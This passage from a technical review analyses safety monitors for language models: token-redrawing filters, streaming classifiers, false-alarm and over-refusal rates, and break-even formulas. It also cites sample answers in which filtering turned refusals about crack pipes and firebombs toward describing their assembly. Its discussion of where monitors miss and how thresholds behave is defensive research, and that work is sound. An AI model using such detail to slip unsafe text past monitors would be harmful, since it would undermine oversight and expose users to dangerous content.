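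The filter may have a modest benefit that the tests missed by chance. The true gain on HH-RLHF could be as high as 5 points, but even then the filter would have repaired, on net, only about 40 percent of the unsafe answers it changed. This calculation also assumes that the false intervention rate was close to its target and that the shares from 200 and 500 prompts are comparable. However, none of the eight runs, which used 10, 20, 40 and 80 candidates on each collection, differed from the base model by more than 2 points, although they probably shared the same prompts.

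A likely explanation is that the filter uses the same threshold to reject tokens and to accept their replacements, though this is an inference from these figures and not a finding of the paper. The threshold has to be low to leave 95 percent of safe answers unchanged, so replacements with low scores also pass. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the filter rejects a token that scores 0.19 but accepts one that scores 0.21, which the predictor estimates will still lead to an unsafe ending 79 percent of the time.

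With exact values this would not matter, because the filter keeps checking and the value of an unsafe answer eventually falls to 0. With estimated values, redrawing searches for text that scores above the threshold, and some of that text is unsafe. In the base model's HH-RLHF answers without the filter, at most 3.4 in 100 were unsafe and stayed above the threshold throughout. With the filter on, nearly all of the 17 unsafe answers stayed above it, since the system had to accept a below-threshold token in only 0.5 percent of answers. A detection rate measured on unfiltered answers can therefore greatly overstate how well the predictor recognizes unsafe text that has passed through the filter.

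The results at higher targets fit this explanation. HH-RLHF harmlessness rose by 13 points between the 5 and 65 percent targets. Newly caught answers can account for at most 3.4 of those points, because the filter was already changing the rest of the unsafe answers at the 5 percent target. At least 9.6 points must come from better outcomes in answers that the filter changed at both targets. Either a stricter test for replacements or an earlier first intervention, before the answer is set on a harmful course, would produce that improvement, but the published figures don't distinguish between them.

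One of the paper's sample answers, produced at the 5 percent target, shows that a replacement may achieve little. A user asks how to make a crack pipe. The base model's answer describes this as illegal and dangerous, and the judge labels it safe. The filter replaces the description of the pipe with "drug paraphernalia item". The new answer also describes the pipe as illegal, but then gives an overview of how people typically construct one, and the judge labels it unsafe.

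The team has since released a newer predictor for Mistral-7B, and its documentation, *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, reports a similar null result. This predictor estimates the probability of an unsafe ending, so a lower threshold is stricter. Calibration to limit false interventions gave a threshold of about 0.80, which corresponds to a value of 0.2. According to the documentation, the unsafe rate at that setting is about the same as the base model's, and the filter "barely intervenes". In the account above, by contrast, the filter intervenes often but achieves little. The page does not report how many answers changed, so it does not establish why the benefit is missing.

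The developers recommend a threshold of 0.3 instead, which requires an estimated value of at least 0.7. On 2,178 unseen HH-RLHF prompts, with 8 candidates per token, this reduced unsafe answers from 46.2 to 35.9 percent. With a sample this large, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average helpfulness score, measured by an independent reward model, fell from 0.532 to 0.466. Unsafe answers fell by 22 percent in relative terms, much less than the 75 percent in the paper's best HH-RLHF results. The two tests used different predictors and thresholds. The prompts or the judging must have differed as well, because the base model's unsafe rate was almost three times as high in the newer test.

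The same documentation describes another possible cause of weak steering. The hidden states a model computes while writing differ slightly from those it computes when it reads a finished text in one pass. A predictor trained on hidden states from finished texts can classify answers well but still fail to steer. This mismatch might have contributed to the paper's 5 percent result, but it cannot fully explain it, because the same predictor steered effectively at higher targets.

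If the shared threshold is the main problem, an operator could use two thresholds. The first, set low by calibration, would determine when the system intervenes. Replacements would then have to reach the second, higher threshold. The limit on false interventions would still hold, because it depends only on whether the system intervenes at all. Einbinder and colleagues did not test this, and it would not help when the alarm comes after the harmful text.

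Stopping answers at the same alarms would also avoid the weak replacements. Of every 100 HH-RLHF answers, at most 3.4 unsafe ones would then run to completion, and up to 4.2 safe ones would be cut short. The redrawing filter came close to that level of safety only at the 65 percent target, where it changed 69 answers in 100. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of stopping, because a stopped answer may already contain harmful text.

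### Comparison with methods that steer every token

Einbinder and colleagues varied the strength of each method and plotted the results, averaging each point over 500 prompts. At comparable levels of harmlessness, filtered answers were closer to the base model's answers than were answers from controlled decoding, ARGS or CARDS. At comparable similarity to the base model, filtered answers also had higher reward-model scores. On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, filtering balanced helpfulness and harmlessness about as well as the other methods, and sometimes better.

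On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter still scored higher on similarity but not on helpfulness. This weakens the case for the filter, because the base model needs correcting most often on this dataset.

The other three methods changed every answer, but some of those changes probably have nothing to do with steering. Controlled decoding, as implemented in these experiments, draws 40 candidates and then randomly picks one, so even at zero strength it would usually write a different answer from ordinary sampling. CARDS, at its mildest setting, accepts every token with an estimated value above about 0.3 when the prompt's value is 0.86, so it should rarely reject anything in a safe answer. By the paper's count, it still changed every answer, perhaps because it used the random numbers in a different order.

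An answer that differs only through random variation is still an ordinary answer from the base model, but it lowers the similarity score because two ordinary answers to the same prompt are seldom identical. The comparison did not include a second set of unsteered answers, which would have shown how much of the similarity gap comes from this variation. The filter does leave answers untouched, but the size of its lead does not measure how badly the other methods distort the text.

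The researchers also split the HH-RLHF prompts by whether the base model's own answer was safe. When that answer was safe, the other methods reduced harmlessness, helpfulness and similarity, while the filter caused no significant loss. When it was unsafe, the filter did about as well as the others, so its advantage comes from leaving safe answers alone.

Random variation also exaggerates this contrast, because resampling alone turns some safe answers unsafe and some unsafe answers safe. A method that rewrites every answer will therefore look harmful on the answers that were originally safe and useful on those that were originally unsafe, even if it doesn't change the overall rate of unsafe answers.

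### Adding noise to the scores

To test how well the filter tolerates errors, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the predictor's scores at every step. A noise level of 2 means the noise had twice the standard deviation of the scores along an answer. They ran the filter at targets of 45 percent for HH-RLHF, 85 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF and 65 percent for BeaverTails. They ran controlled decoding at a strength of 0.2 to make the two methods' requirements on the average value roughly equal. The table gives the share of harmless answers.

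| Collection and method | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, filter | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 90.5% | 91.5% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 93.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, controlled decoding | 79.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails, filter | 92.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
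| BeaverTails, controlled decoding | 88.5% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 87.0% |

The researchers present the filter's lead in 14 of the 15 comparisons as evidence of its robustness, but it already led by an average of 7 points without noise. At a noise level of 1, the filter's average harmlessness had fallen by about 4 points and that of controlled decoding had risen by 1, leaving a lead of less than 2 points. At a level of 2, the lead was about 5 points. These changes are uncertain because each figure has a standard error of 1.6 to 2.9 points, but they give no sign that noise hurts the filter less than controlled decoding. The results do show that the filter, at these aggressive settings, stays safer than a mild version of controlled decoding.

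Even the highest noise level, twice the scores' usual variation, may be small compared with the differences between safe and dangerous prompts, because the training penalty on jumps between neighboring tokens keeps scores fairly steady within an answer. The test also reports only harmlessness. Noise pushes scores below the threshold more often, so an operator would want to know how many more safe answers the noisy filter changed.

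### Retries and speed

The number of candidates had little effect. At the 65 percent target on HH-RLHF, harmlessness was 94.0 percent with 10 candidates and 96.5 percent with 80, a difference that could be due to chance. Helpfulness did not change noticeably either.

At the 85 percent target on HH-RLHF, 68 percent of answers had at least one point where all 40 candidates failed, so the system often maximized the estimate instead of filtering. The share was only 9.5 percent at the 65 percent target on the same dataset. At the 85 percent target, it was 6.5 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF and 7.5 percent on BeaverTails. The frequent failures on HH-RLHF may be one reason that raising the target from 65 to 85 percent changed so many more answers there without making them safer.

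Stricter filtering also slows the model down. On HH-RLHF with 40 candidates, speed fell from 68.9 tokens per second at the 5 percent target to 61.7 at 45 percent and 44.7 at 85 percent. A 300-token answer would take 4.4 seconds at the 5 percent target and 6.7 seconds at 85 percent. Speed fell less on BeaverTails, from 70.0 to 53.7 tokens per second. The other steering methods ran at roughly similar speeds.

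The researchers also built a version for vLLM, widely used software for running language models. With Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF prompts, it was faster than their original version and ran at similar speeds at the 5 and 85 percent targets. It slowed down as the number of candidates grew, and the extra candidates achieved little, which favors a limit of about 10.

### Safer and larger models

All of these results come from small models that often answer the test prompts unsafely. Without a filter, 14 to 24 percent of answers were unsafe in the paper's three collections, and 46 percent were unsafe in the later test of Mistral-7B. A filter would improve safety less in a safer model. If only 1 answer in 100 were unsafe, a filter with a 45 percent target could change about 45 safe answers to repair at most one unsafe answer. With a 5 percent target, it would change about 5 safe answers for the same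 possible repair, but the experiments found no benefit at that target. The prompts came from fixed public collections, so the results do not cover an attacker who adapts to the filter.

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments or tried the filter on a larger model. The closest later work tests related ideas. *ForeSight* (2026) uses the hidden states after an answer's first token to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. It includes a small experiment in which these predictions guide resampling, but describes the experiment as a sanity check, not a complete defense.

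*SingProbe Technical Report* also describes using a probe's scores to constrain what the model writes. Ant Group has released versions of the probe for 29 open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss models, and software for running the probes in vLLM. Other researchers could use these tools to test filtering on larger models, but they would first need to retrain or recalibrate the probe, because it was deliberately trained to give low scores to openings that are still harmless but may lead to harm.

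## What a false alarm costs: changed answers, refusals and the break-even point

The false intervention rate counts every disturbed safe answer once, whether the user loses a word or the whole reply. To decide whether a monitor is worth running, an operator also has to know how those answers change and how much harm the monitor prevents.

### Four ways an interrupted safe answer can end

After a false alarm, the new answer may be just as good, as when a recipe calls for "warm" water instead of "lukewarm". It may be less useful because it leaves out a step or strays from the question. It may also become a refusal or stop partway through. In the worst case, the monitor turns a safe answer into an unsafe one.

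If a system stops after an alarm, the user never gets the rest of the answer, but the system adds no new text that could be unsafe. A system that redraws tokens can produce any of the four results.

Einbinder and colleagues print six pairs of answers with and without their filter, and in three of them a safe answer became unsafe. Two are the crack pipe and emotional manipulation examples, and in the third a user asks about making firebombs. Both answers to that question begin with a statement that the model does not support making them. The base model's answer then suggests legal projects and reading on the history of the name, while the filtered answer adds a disclaimer that its information is for educational purposes and starts to describe how the device is assembled. In all three cases the user asked for something harmful and the base model mostly warned against it, so redrawing gave the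 model another chance to comply.

The researchers chose some of the examples to show where the method needs improvement, so three out of six is not an estimate of how often disturbed safe answers turn unsafe. Their overall results do put an upper limit on that rate. At the 65 percent target on HH-RLHF, for every 100 answers, the filter disturbs about 55 safe ones, and only 4 of the finished answers are unsafe. Even if all 4 had started out safe, no more than 7 percent of the disturbed safe answers turned unsafe. At the 45 percent target, the limit is 17 percent. The 5 percent target gives no useful limit, because the filter disturbs only about 4 safe answers and 17 of the 100 finished answers are unsafe.

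The harmlessness score is the same for all the disturbed answers that stayed safe, including any that became vague or turned into refusals.

### Why the helpfulness score does not measure over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could have answered safely, or cutting the answer short. The helpfulness score in the same experiments can't isolate over-refusal, because the judge marks a moral refusal as unhelpful whether the request was dangerous or harmless. The score therefore falls both when the filter blocks a carjacking guide and when it blocks a harmless answer about car locks.

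Between the 5 and 65 percent targets on HH-RLHF, harmlessness rose by 13 points and helpfulness fell by 7. If the whole rise in harmlessness came from refusals replacing harmful, compliant answers, helpfulness would have fallen by 13 points even with no harmless requests refused. Refusals that the operator wants could therefore explain the whole 7-point fall. But if such refusals accounted for only 3 of the 13 points, the other 4 points of lost helpfulness would have to come from elsewhere, possibly from refusals of harmless requests. With about 200 prompts per setting, part of the fall could also be chance.

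Looking only at prompts whose original answer was safe does not solve the problem, because many safe answers to harmful prompts are refusals. The judge already marks these as unhelpful, so the filter cannot lower their helpfulness rating.

### Prompts that only look harmful

A direct test for false alarms uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The best-known collection is XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024). *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that it pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe prompts. For example, a question about how to "kill a process" is about closing a computer program. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. OR-Bench applies the same idea on a much larger scale. A test needs both kinds because a monitor that never intervenes would get a perfect score on the safe prompts.

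A common scoring method can miss answers that a false alarm has spoiled. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses this method, in which a language model sorts each answer into direct refusal, safe partial compliance or full compliance, and the last two count as successes. Partial compliance includes answers that redirect the user to safety advice, so a short lecture in reply to a harmless question would count as a success. An answer that a monitor cuts off in midsentence may not count as a refusal either, because it contains no explicit refusal. To evaluate a monitor, researchers would need to record its interventions and compare each answer it changed with the answer the model gives to the same prompt without the monitor.

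*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) comes close to such a test. It studies a method that revises tokens in diffusion language models, which fill in and refine many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The researchers ran all 450 XSTest prompts with three random seeds. The measured refusal rate for the same answers varied with the refusal detector used. One detector looks for stock phrases, so a method that changes the opening words can seem to reduce refusals more than it does.

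The researchers also used a separate classifier, WildGuard, to check whether the answers to the unsafe prompts were harmful. In one setting, which they call warm-up, it classified 6.9 percent of the answers from a model named Dream as harmful, compared with none when they left the model's sampling unchanged. Testing only the safe prompts would have missed this increase.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published XSTest or OR-Bench results for a monitor that redraws tokens in an ordinary left-to-right model. The nearest evidence measures only false alarms, with no fallback in use. Kavumba and colleagues' monitor raised false alarms on 4.5 percent of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones. *SingProbe Technical Report* gives far lower rates on five collections of mostly benign prompts. On average, its probe flagged 0.04 percent of the answers from one model and 0.01 percent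 from another, about the same as the best versions of Qwen3Guard's streaming monitor. Some of the flagged answers may have been unsafe, since nobody had checked the collections thoroughly. The two studies used different monitors, but the gap of more than a hundredfold probably also arises because answers to ordinary prompts are much easier to classify.

The share of messages a monitor flags can differ even between two collections of everyday prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1 percent of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, they flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of messages from LMSYS-Chat, a similar collection. Resetting the thresholds to flag 1 percent of LMSYS-Chat messages made the monitors miss more. WildGuard, for example, let through 258 of 344 test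 requests, up from 177.

The same study found that every monitor caught requests the model refused more often than requests it answered. One probe caught refused requests 3.2 times as often at the first threshold and 11.3 times as often at the second. An alarm barely affects the user when the model was going to refuse anyway, but it also prevents little harm. An operator who counts such alarms as successful detections will overestimate the monitor's benefit.

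### Refusal rates of deployed systems that stop answers

Anthropic has published refusal rates for classifiers that stop an answer when they detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. At every token, the second predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system ends the answer if the prediction passes a threshold.

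As in training a value predictor, each prefix gets the label of the complete answer. But the training answers came from a model without safety training, which wrote harmful and harmless examples on request, so the score is not the probability that the guarded model will finish safely.

The first version of the classifiers raised refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more per million requests. According to Anthropic's announcement, the increase was not statistically significant, so the true effect could have been considerably smaller or larger. The classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86 to 4.4 percent.

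The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first screens every exchange with a linear probe. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05 percent of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. This shadow deployment scored real traffic without acting on it, so it could not measure how users react to a blocked answer.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 percent drop, from the original 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. Another comparison, in the research paper, shows a smaller improvement. In the table below, a vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

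| System | Production queries refused | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Computing cost, first system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 8.8 | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

By this comparison, the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the first generation and slightly more than the two intermediate designs. Its main advantage is its lower cost. It also had the lowest vulnerability rate, but that figure is based on a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be higher than the first generation's.

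The 0.05 percent is a share of all queries, including any that deserved a refusal. Nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false intervention rate cannot be much higher than 0.05 percent and may be lower. The rate is low partly because few people ask about anything close to weapons of mass destruction. It may be higher for scientists. When tested by itself, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier did.

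The lowest target that Einbinder and colleagues tested, 5 percent, is a hundred times higher than 0.05 percent. The two rates measure different things, though, because after a redraw the user usually still gets a complete and possibly equally good answer. An operator who wanted to stop answers at a rate of 0.05 percent, using conformal risk control's average guarantee, would need at least 1,999 safe calibration answers, more than twice as many as the HH-RLHF experiments had.

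### How a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms

Karnik and Bansal's detection figures for BRT-Align on Llama2-7b illustrate the effect of base rates. The worst-case version correctly classified 98.5 percent of unsafe answers and 75.0 percent of safe ones, and 14.1 percent of the model's answers to BeaverTails prompts were unsafe.

About 141 of every 1,000 answers to those prompts are unsafe. If both accuracy figures hold for those prompts, the monitor flags 139 of the unsafe answers and 215 of the 859 safe ones, so 61 percent of its 354 alarms are false. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of unsafe answers. The first three shares are Llama2-7b's measured rates on three prompt collections, and the last two are hypothetical.

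| Share of answers unsafe | Unsafe answers flagged per 1,000 | Safe answers flagged per 1,000 | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1% (BeaverTails) | 139 | 215 | 61% |
| 11.5% (RealToxicity) | 113 | 221 | 66% |
| 4.1% (UltraSafety) | 40 | 240 | 86% |
| 1% | 10 | 247 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 250 | 99.6% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. As the model becomes safer, the monitor has fewer unsafe answers to catch but raises nearly as many false alarms. A developer who improves the model's safety training therefore also has to make the monitor more selective to keep the same ratio of unsafe answers caught to false alarms.

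### The break-even condition

A monitor is worth using if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes. Five quantities, in addition to the share *P* of answers that are safe without the monitor, determine this:

- *D*, the detection rate
- *R*, the repair rate, or share of detected unsafe answers that the fallback makes safe
- *F*, the false intervention rate
- *G*, the damage rate, or share of disturbed safe answers that the fallback ruins
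- *w*, the number of ruined safe answers that would be as bad as one unsafe answer

An answer is unsafe, detected and repaired with probability (1 − *P*) × *D* × *R*. It is safe, disturbed and ruined with probability *P* × *F* × *G*. The monitor does more good than harm if

(1 − *P*) × *D* × *R* × *w* > *P* × *F* × *G*.

Solving for the false intervention rate gives the highest rate the operator can afford:

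*F* < (1 − *P*)/*P* × *DRw*/*G*.

The first factor is the odds of an unsafe answer. If those odds fall to a tenth, the maximum acceptable false intervention rate also falls to a tenth.

For a system that stops answers, *G* is close to 1 because the user loses the rest of a safe answer. *R* is also close to 1 if the system acts before the user sees anything dangerous, but it can be lower in practice. When Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

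The next table gives the smallest *w* at which stopping is worthwhile, assuming that *R* and *G* are 1 and that the monitor detects 80 percent of unsafe answers, as in the earlier calibration example.

| Share of answers unsafe | 5% of safe answers stopped | 0.05% of safe answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 6.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 62 | 0.62 |

When 14 percent of answers are unsafe, stopping 5 percent of the safe ones is worthwhile even if an unsafe answer is less than half as bad as a lost safe one. When only 0.1 percent are unsafe, an unsafe answer would have to be as bad as 62 lost safe ones to justify stopping the same share. That may be true of instructions for making a nerve agent, but it is hard to argue for a rude word. The last column is somewhat optimistic, because a real monitor with such a low false intervention rate would probably detect fewer unsafe answers.

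When a fallback can lead to several outcomes, the operator can replace *G* with the average loss per disturbed answer. Suppose that of 100 disturbed safe answers, 70 stay equally good, 20 lose 30 percent of their usefulness, 5 become refusals and 5 turn unsafe. If *w* is 10, the total losses for these groups are 0, 6, 5 and 50, which average 0.61 per answer. The five unsafe answers account for 82 percent of the total loss, so a small share of unsafe redraws can add more loss than all the refusals.

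### Applying the condition to steering and redrawing

On the three collections combined, BRT-Align raised the share of inoffensive Llama2-7b answers from 90.1 to 95.9 percent, a gain of 58 per 1,000. If it repaired 73 percent of the 99 unsafe answers per 1,000, its rate in the tests on failed prompts, it made about 72 of them safe. The difference between 72 and 58 suggests that it also turned about 14 safe answers offensive, roughly 6 percent of the 225 it would have flagged, though this is only a rough estimate.

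On safety alone, the 72 repairs easily outweigh the 14 failures, for a net gain of 58. But steering would also have altered about 211 other safe answers. Since 58 divided by 211 is 0.27, steering would do more harm than good if the average loss of usefulness in those answers were more than about a quarter as bad as one offensive answer. Karnik and Bansal did not measure usefulness directly, so their results don't show whether the loss would be that large.

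Value-filtered decoding can be judged similarly, by how many safe answers it disturbs for each additional safe one. It disturbs about four to six on HH-RLHF at targets from 25 to 85 percent, and eight to ten on BeaverTails at targets from 45 percent up. These figures already subtract the safe answers that turned unsafe. The filter is therefore worthwhile on HH-RLHF if preventing one unsafe answer outweighs the average loss of usefulness from disturbing up to six safe ones. This condition is easily met if most redrawn answers are as good as the originals. At the 5 percent target, the experiments found no gain in safety, so any loss of usefulness would put the filter below break-even.

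The effect of a single redraw can also be calculated. Let the value be *v* before the system replaces a token and *v*′ afterward, and suppose the base model then finishes without further intervention. An answer that was going to be unsafe becomes safe with probability (1 − *v*)*v*′, and one that was going to be safe becomes unsafe with probability *v*(1 − *v*′). The difference is

(1 − *v*)*v*′ − *v*(1 − *v*′) = *v*′ − *v*.

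Replacing a token valued at 0.19 with one valued at 0.21 improves safety by only 2 percentage points, even though it may completely change the rest of the answer. Replacing it with a token valued at 0.8 would improve safety by 61 points with about the same disruption. This difference is the argument for giving replacements their own, higher threshold.

For a system that stops answers, the severity *w* also determines the best threshold. Stopping at a value of *v* prevents an unsafe ending with probability 1 − *v* and loses a safe one with probability *v*. It pays off if (1 − *v*)*w* > *v*, or

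*v* < *w*/(1 + *w*).

The threshold should be 0.5 if an unsafe answer is as bad as one lost safe answer, and 0.95 if it is as bad as 19. These thresholds assume the only choices are to stop immediately or never stop. When the text so far is harmless, waiting a few tokens to see whether the value recovers may be better than either. The rule also depends on accurate values.

### Accurate alarms that made AI agents worse

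In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a monitor that predicts failure well interrupts AI agents. The experiments concern whole actions in multistep tasks, such as running a search, not single tokens. The monitor was a small language model that estimated, at each step, how likely the agent was to fail. The researchers trained it much like a value predictor, by labeling every step with the final outcome. On new tasks, its ROC-AUC was 0.94.

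When the estimated risk passed a threshold, normally 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested both fallbacks with and without a correction for overconfident predictions. The table shows the success rates of these four versions on 100 HotPotQA questions. In the last column, the system undoes actions only in runs that would otherwise have failed.

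| Agent | No intervention | Best of the four versions | Worst of the four | Perfect failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% | 64.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% | 68.0% |

None of the versions did better than leaving the agents alone, and MiniMax lost at least 25 points. Even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points, because agents often failed again after the system undid an action. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. That method never disrupts a run in progress, but it roughly doubles the compute.

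Changing the threshold did not help. Qwen's success rate was 57 percent without intervention and lower at all six thresholds tested, from 0.4 to 0.9. The best threshold gave 54 percent, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions, but the worst gave only 43 percent.

When the system intervened at random steps, as often as the monitor did at its normal threshold, the success rate was 49 percent, compared with 51 percent when the monitor triggered the interventions. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the interruption itself. On HotPotQA, all the harm the researchers traced came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded right away. Undoing a correct answer often made the agent abandon it and start unnecessary searches. The researchers recommend not intervening in the first two steps.

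Vasudev and colleagues summarize these effects with a simpler version of the break-even condition. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the system rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

so intervening helps only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). Here *r* combines detection and repair, *d* combines false alarms and damage, and a rescued run counts as much as a spoiled one. For MiniMax, the researchers found that *d* was 7.3 times *r*. Intervening would therefore help only if the agent failed on more than 88 percent of tasks, and on HotPotQA it failed on 36 percent.

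The condition also correctly predicted that intervention would help on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that Qwen usually fails. In a pilot with 50 tasks, *r* was 12 percent and *d* was 56 percent, which put the break-even failure rate at 82 percent, below the actual rate of 89 percent. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. The pilot was weak evidence, because *d* depends entirely on the tasks that succeeded, and only about 5 of the 50 did in each run.

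A token filter may do less damage than either of these fallbacks. An agent that receives a warning or finds its action undone may change its whole plan, whereas a language model that continues from a redrawn token has no record of the rejected one. The break-even condition still applies to token filters, but the agents' values of *r* and *d* do not. An operator can measure *r* and *d* for a filter by running the same prompts with and without the monitor and counting the repaired and damaged answers. If 14 percent of answers are unsafe, a pilot with 50 prompts would produce only about 7 unsafe answers, so the pilot would need many more prompts.

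### How few false alarms a robot can afford

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied similar reasoning to robots. It saved the state of simulated robots at many points during a task, then ran 128,340 continuations from those points to find out what different interventions would have achieved.

In their main cost calculation, an alarm stops the robot and starts the task over. A correct alarm saves the time the robot would have spent before failing, while a false alarm wastes a reset and requires another attempt. The highest affordable false alarm rate is

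(odds of failure) × (detection rate) × (saving per correct alarm) / (cost per false alarm).

For one monitor, 13.7 percent of runs failed, which gives odds of 0.159. The monitor detected 87.9 percent of the failures, on average 87 steps before they would have timed out. The researchers priced a typical successful run at a tenth of a reset, so each correct alarm saved about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm cost about 1.24. The result is

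0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 0.010,

or about 1 percent. The researchers had chosen the monitor's threshold for a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and on new runs it was 7.25 percent. Using the monitor was therefore more expensive than never intervening. Even an ideal detector that recognized every failure at the first step could afford a false alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 percent in the two main test conditions.

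These limits are strict partly because a failed run in the simulation only wastes time. An unsafe answer can do much more harm than a wasted attempt, which raises *w* and the acceptable false alarm rate. Real robots can also break things, which the simulation did not account for.

Responding to alarms with a short recovery movement instead of a full reset cut the extra cost of using the monitors by a factor of 3 to 13, but they still did not clearly beat never intervening. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also chose thresholds by minimizing cost on separate validation runs, instead of aiming for a fixed false alarm rate. For five of the eight combinations of monitor and fallback, the resulting threshold raised no alarms on the test runs. Monitors saved money in some tests with deliberately weakened robots, and the largest saving came where 34 percent of runs failed.
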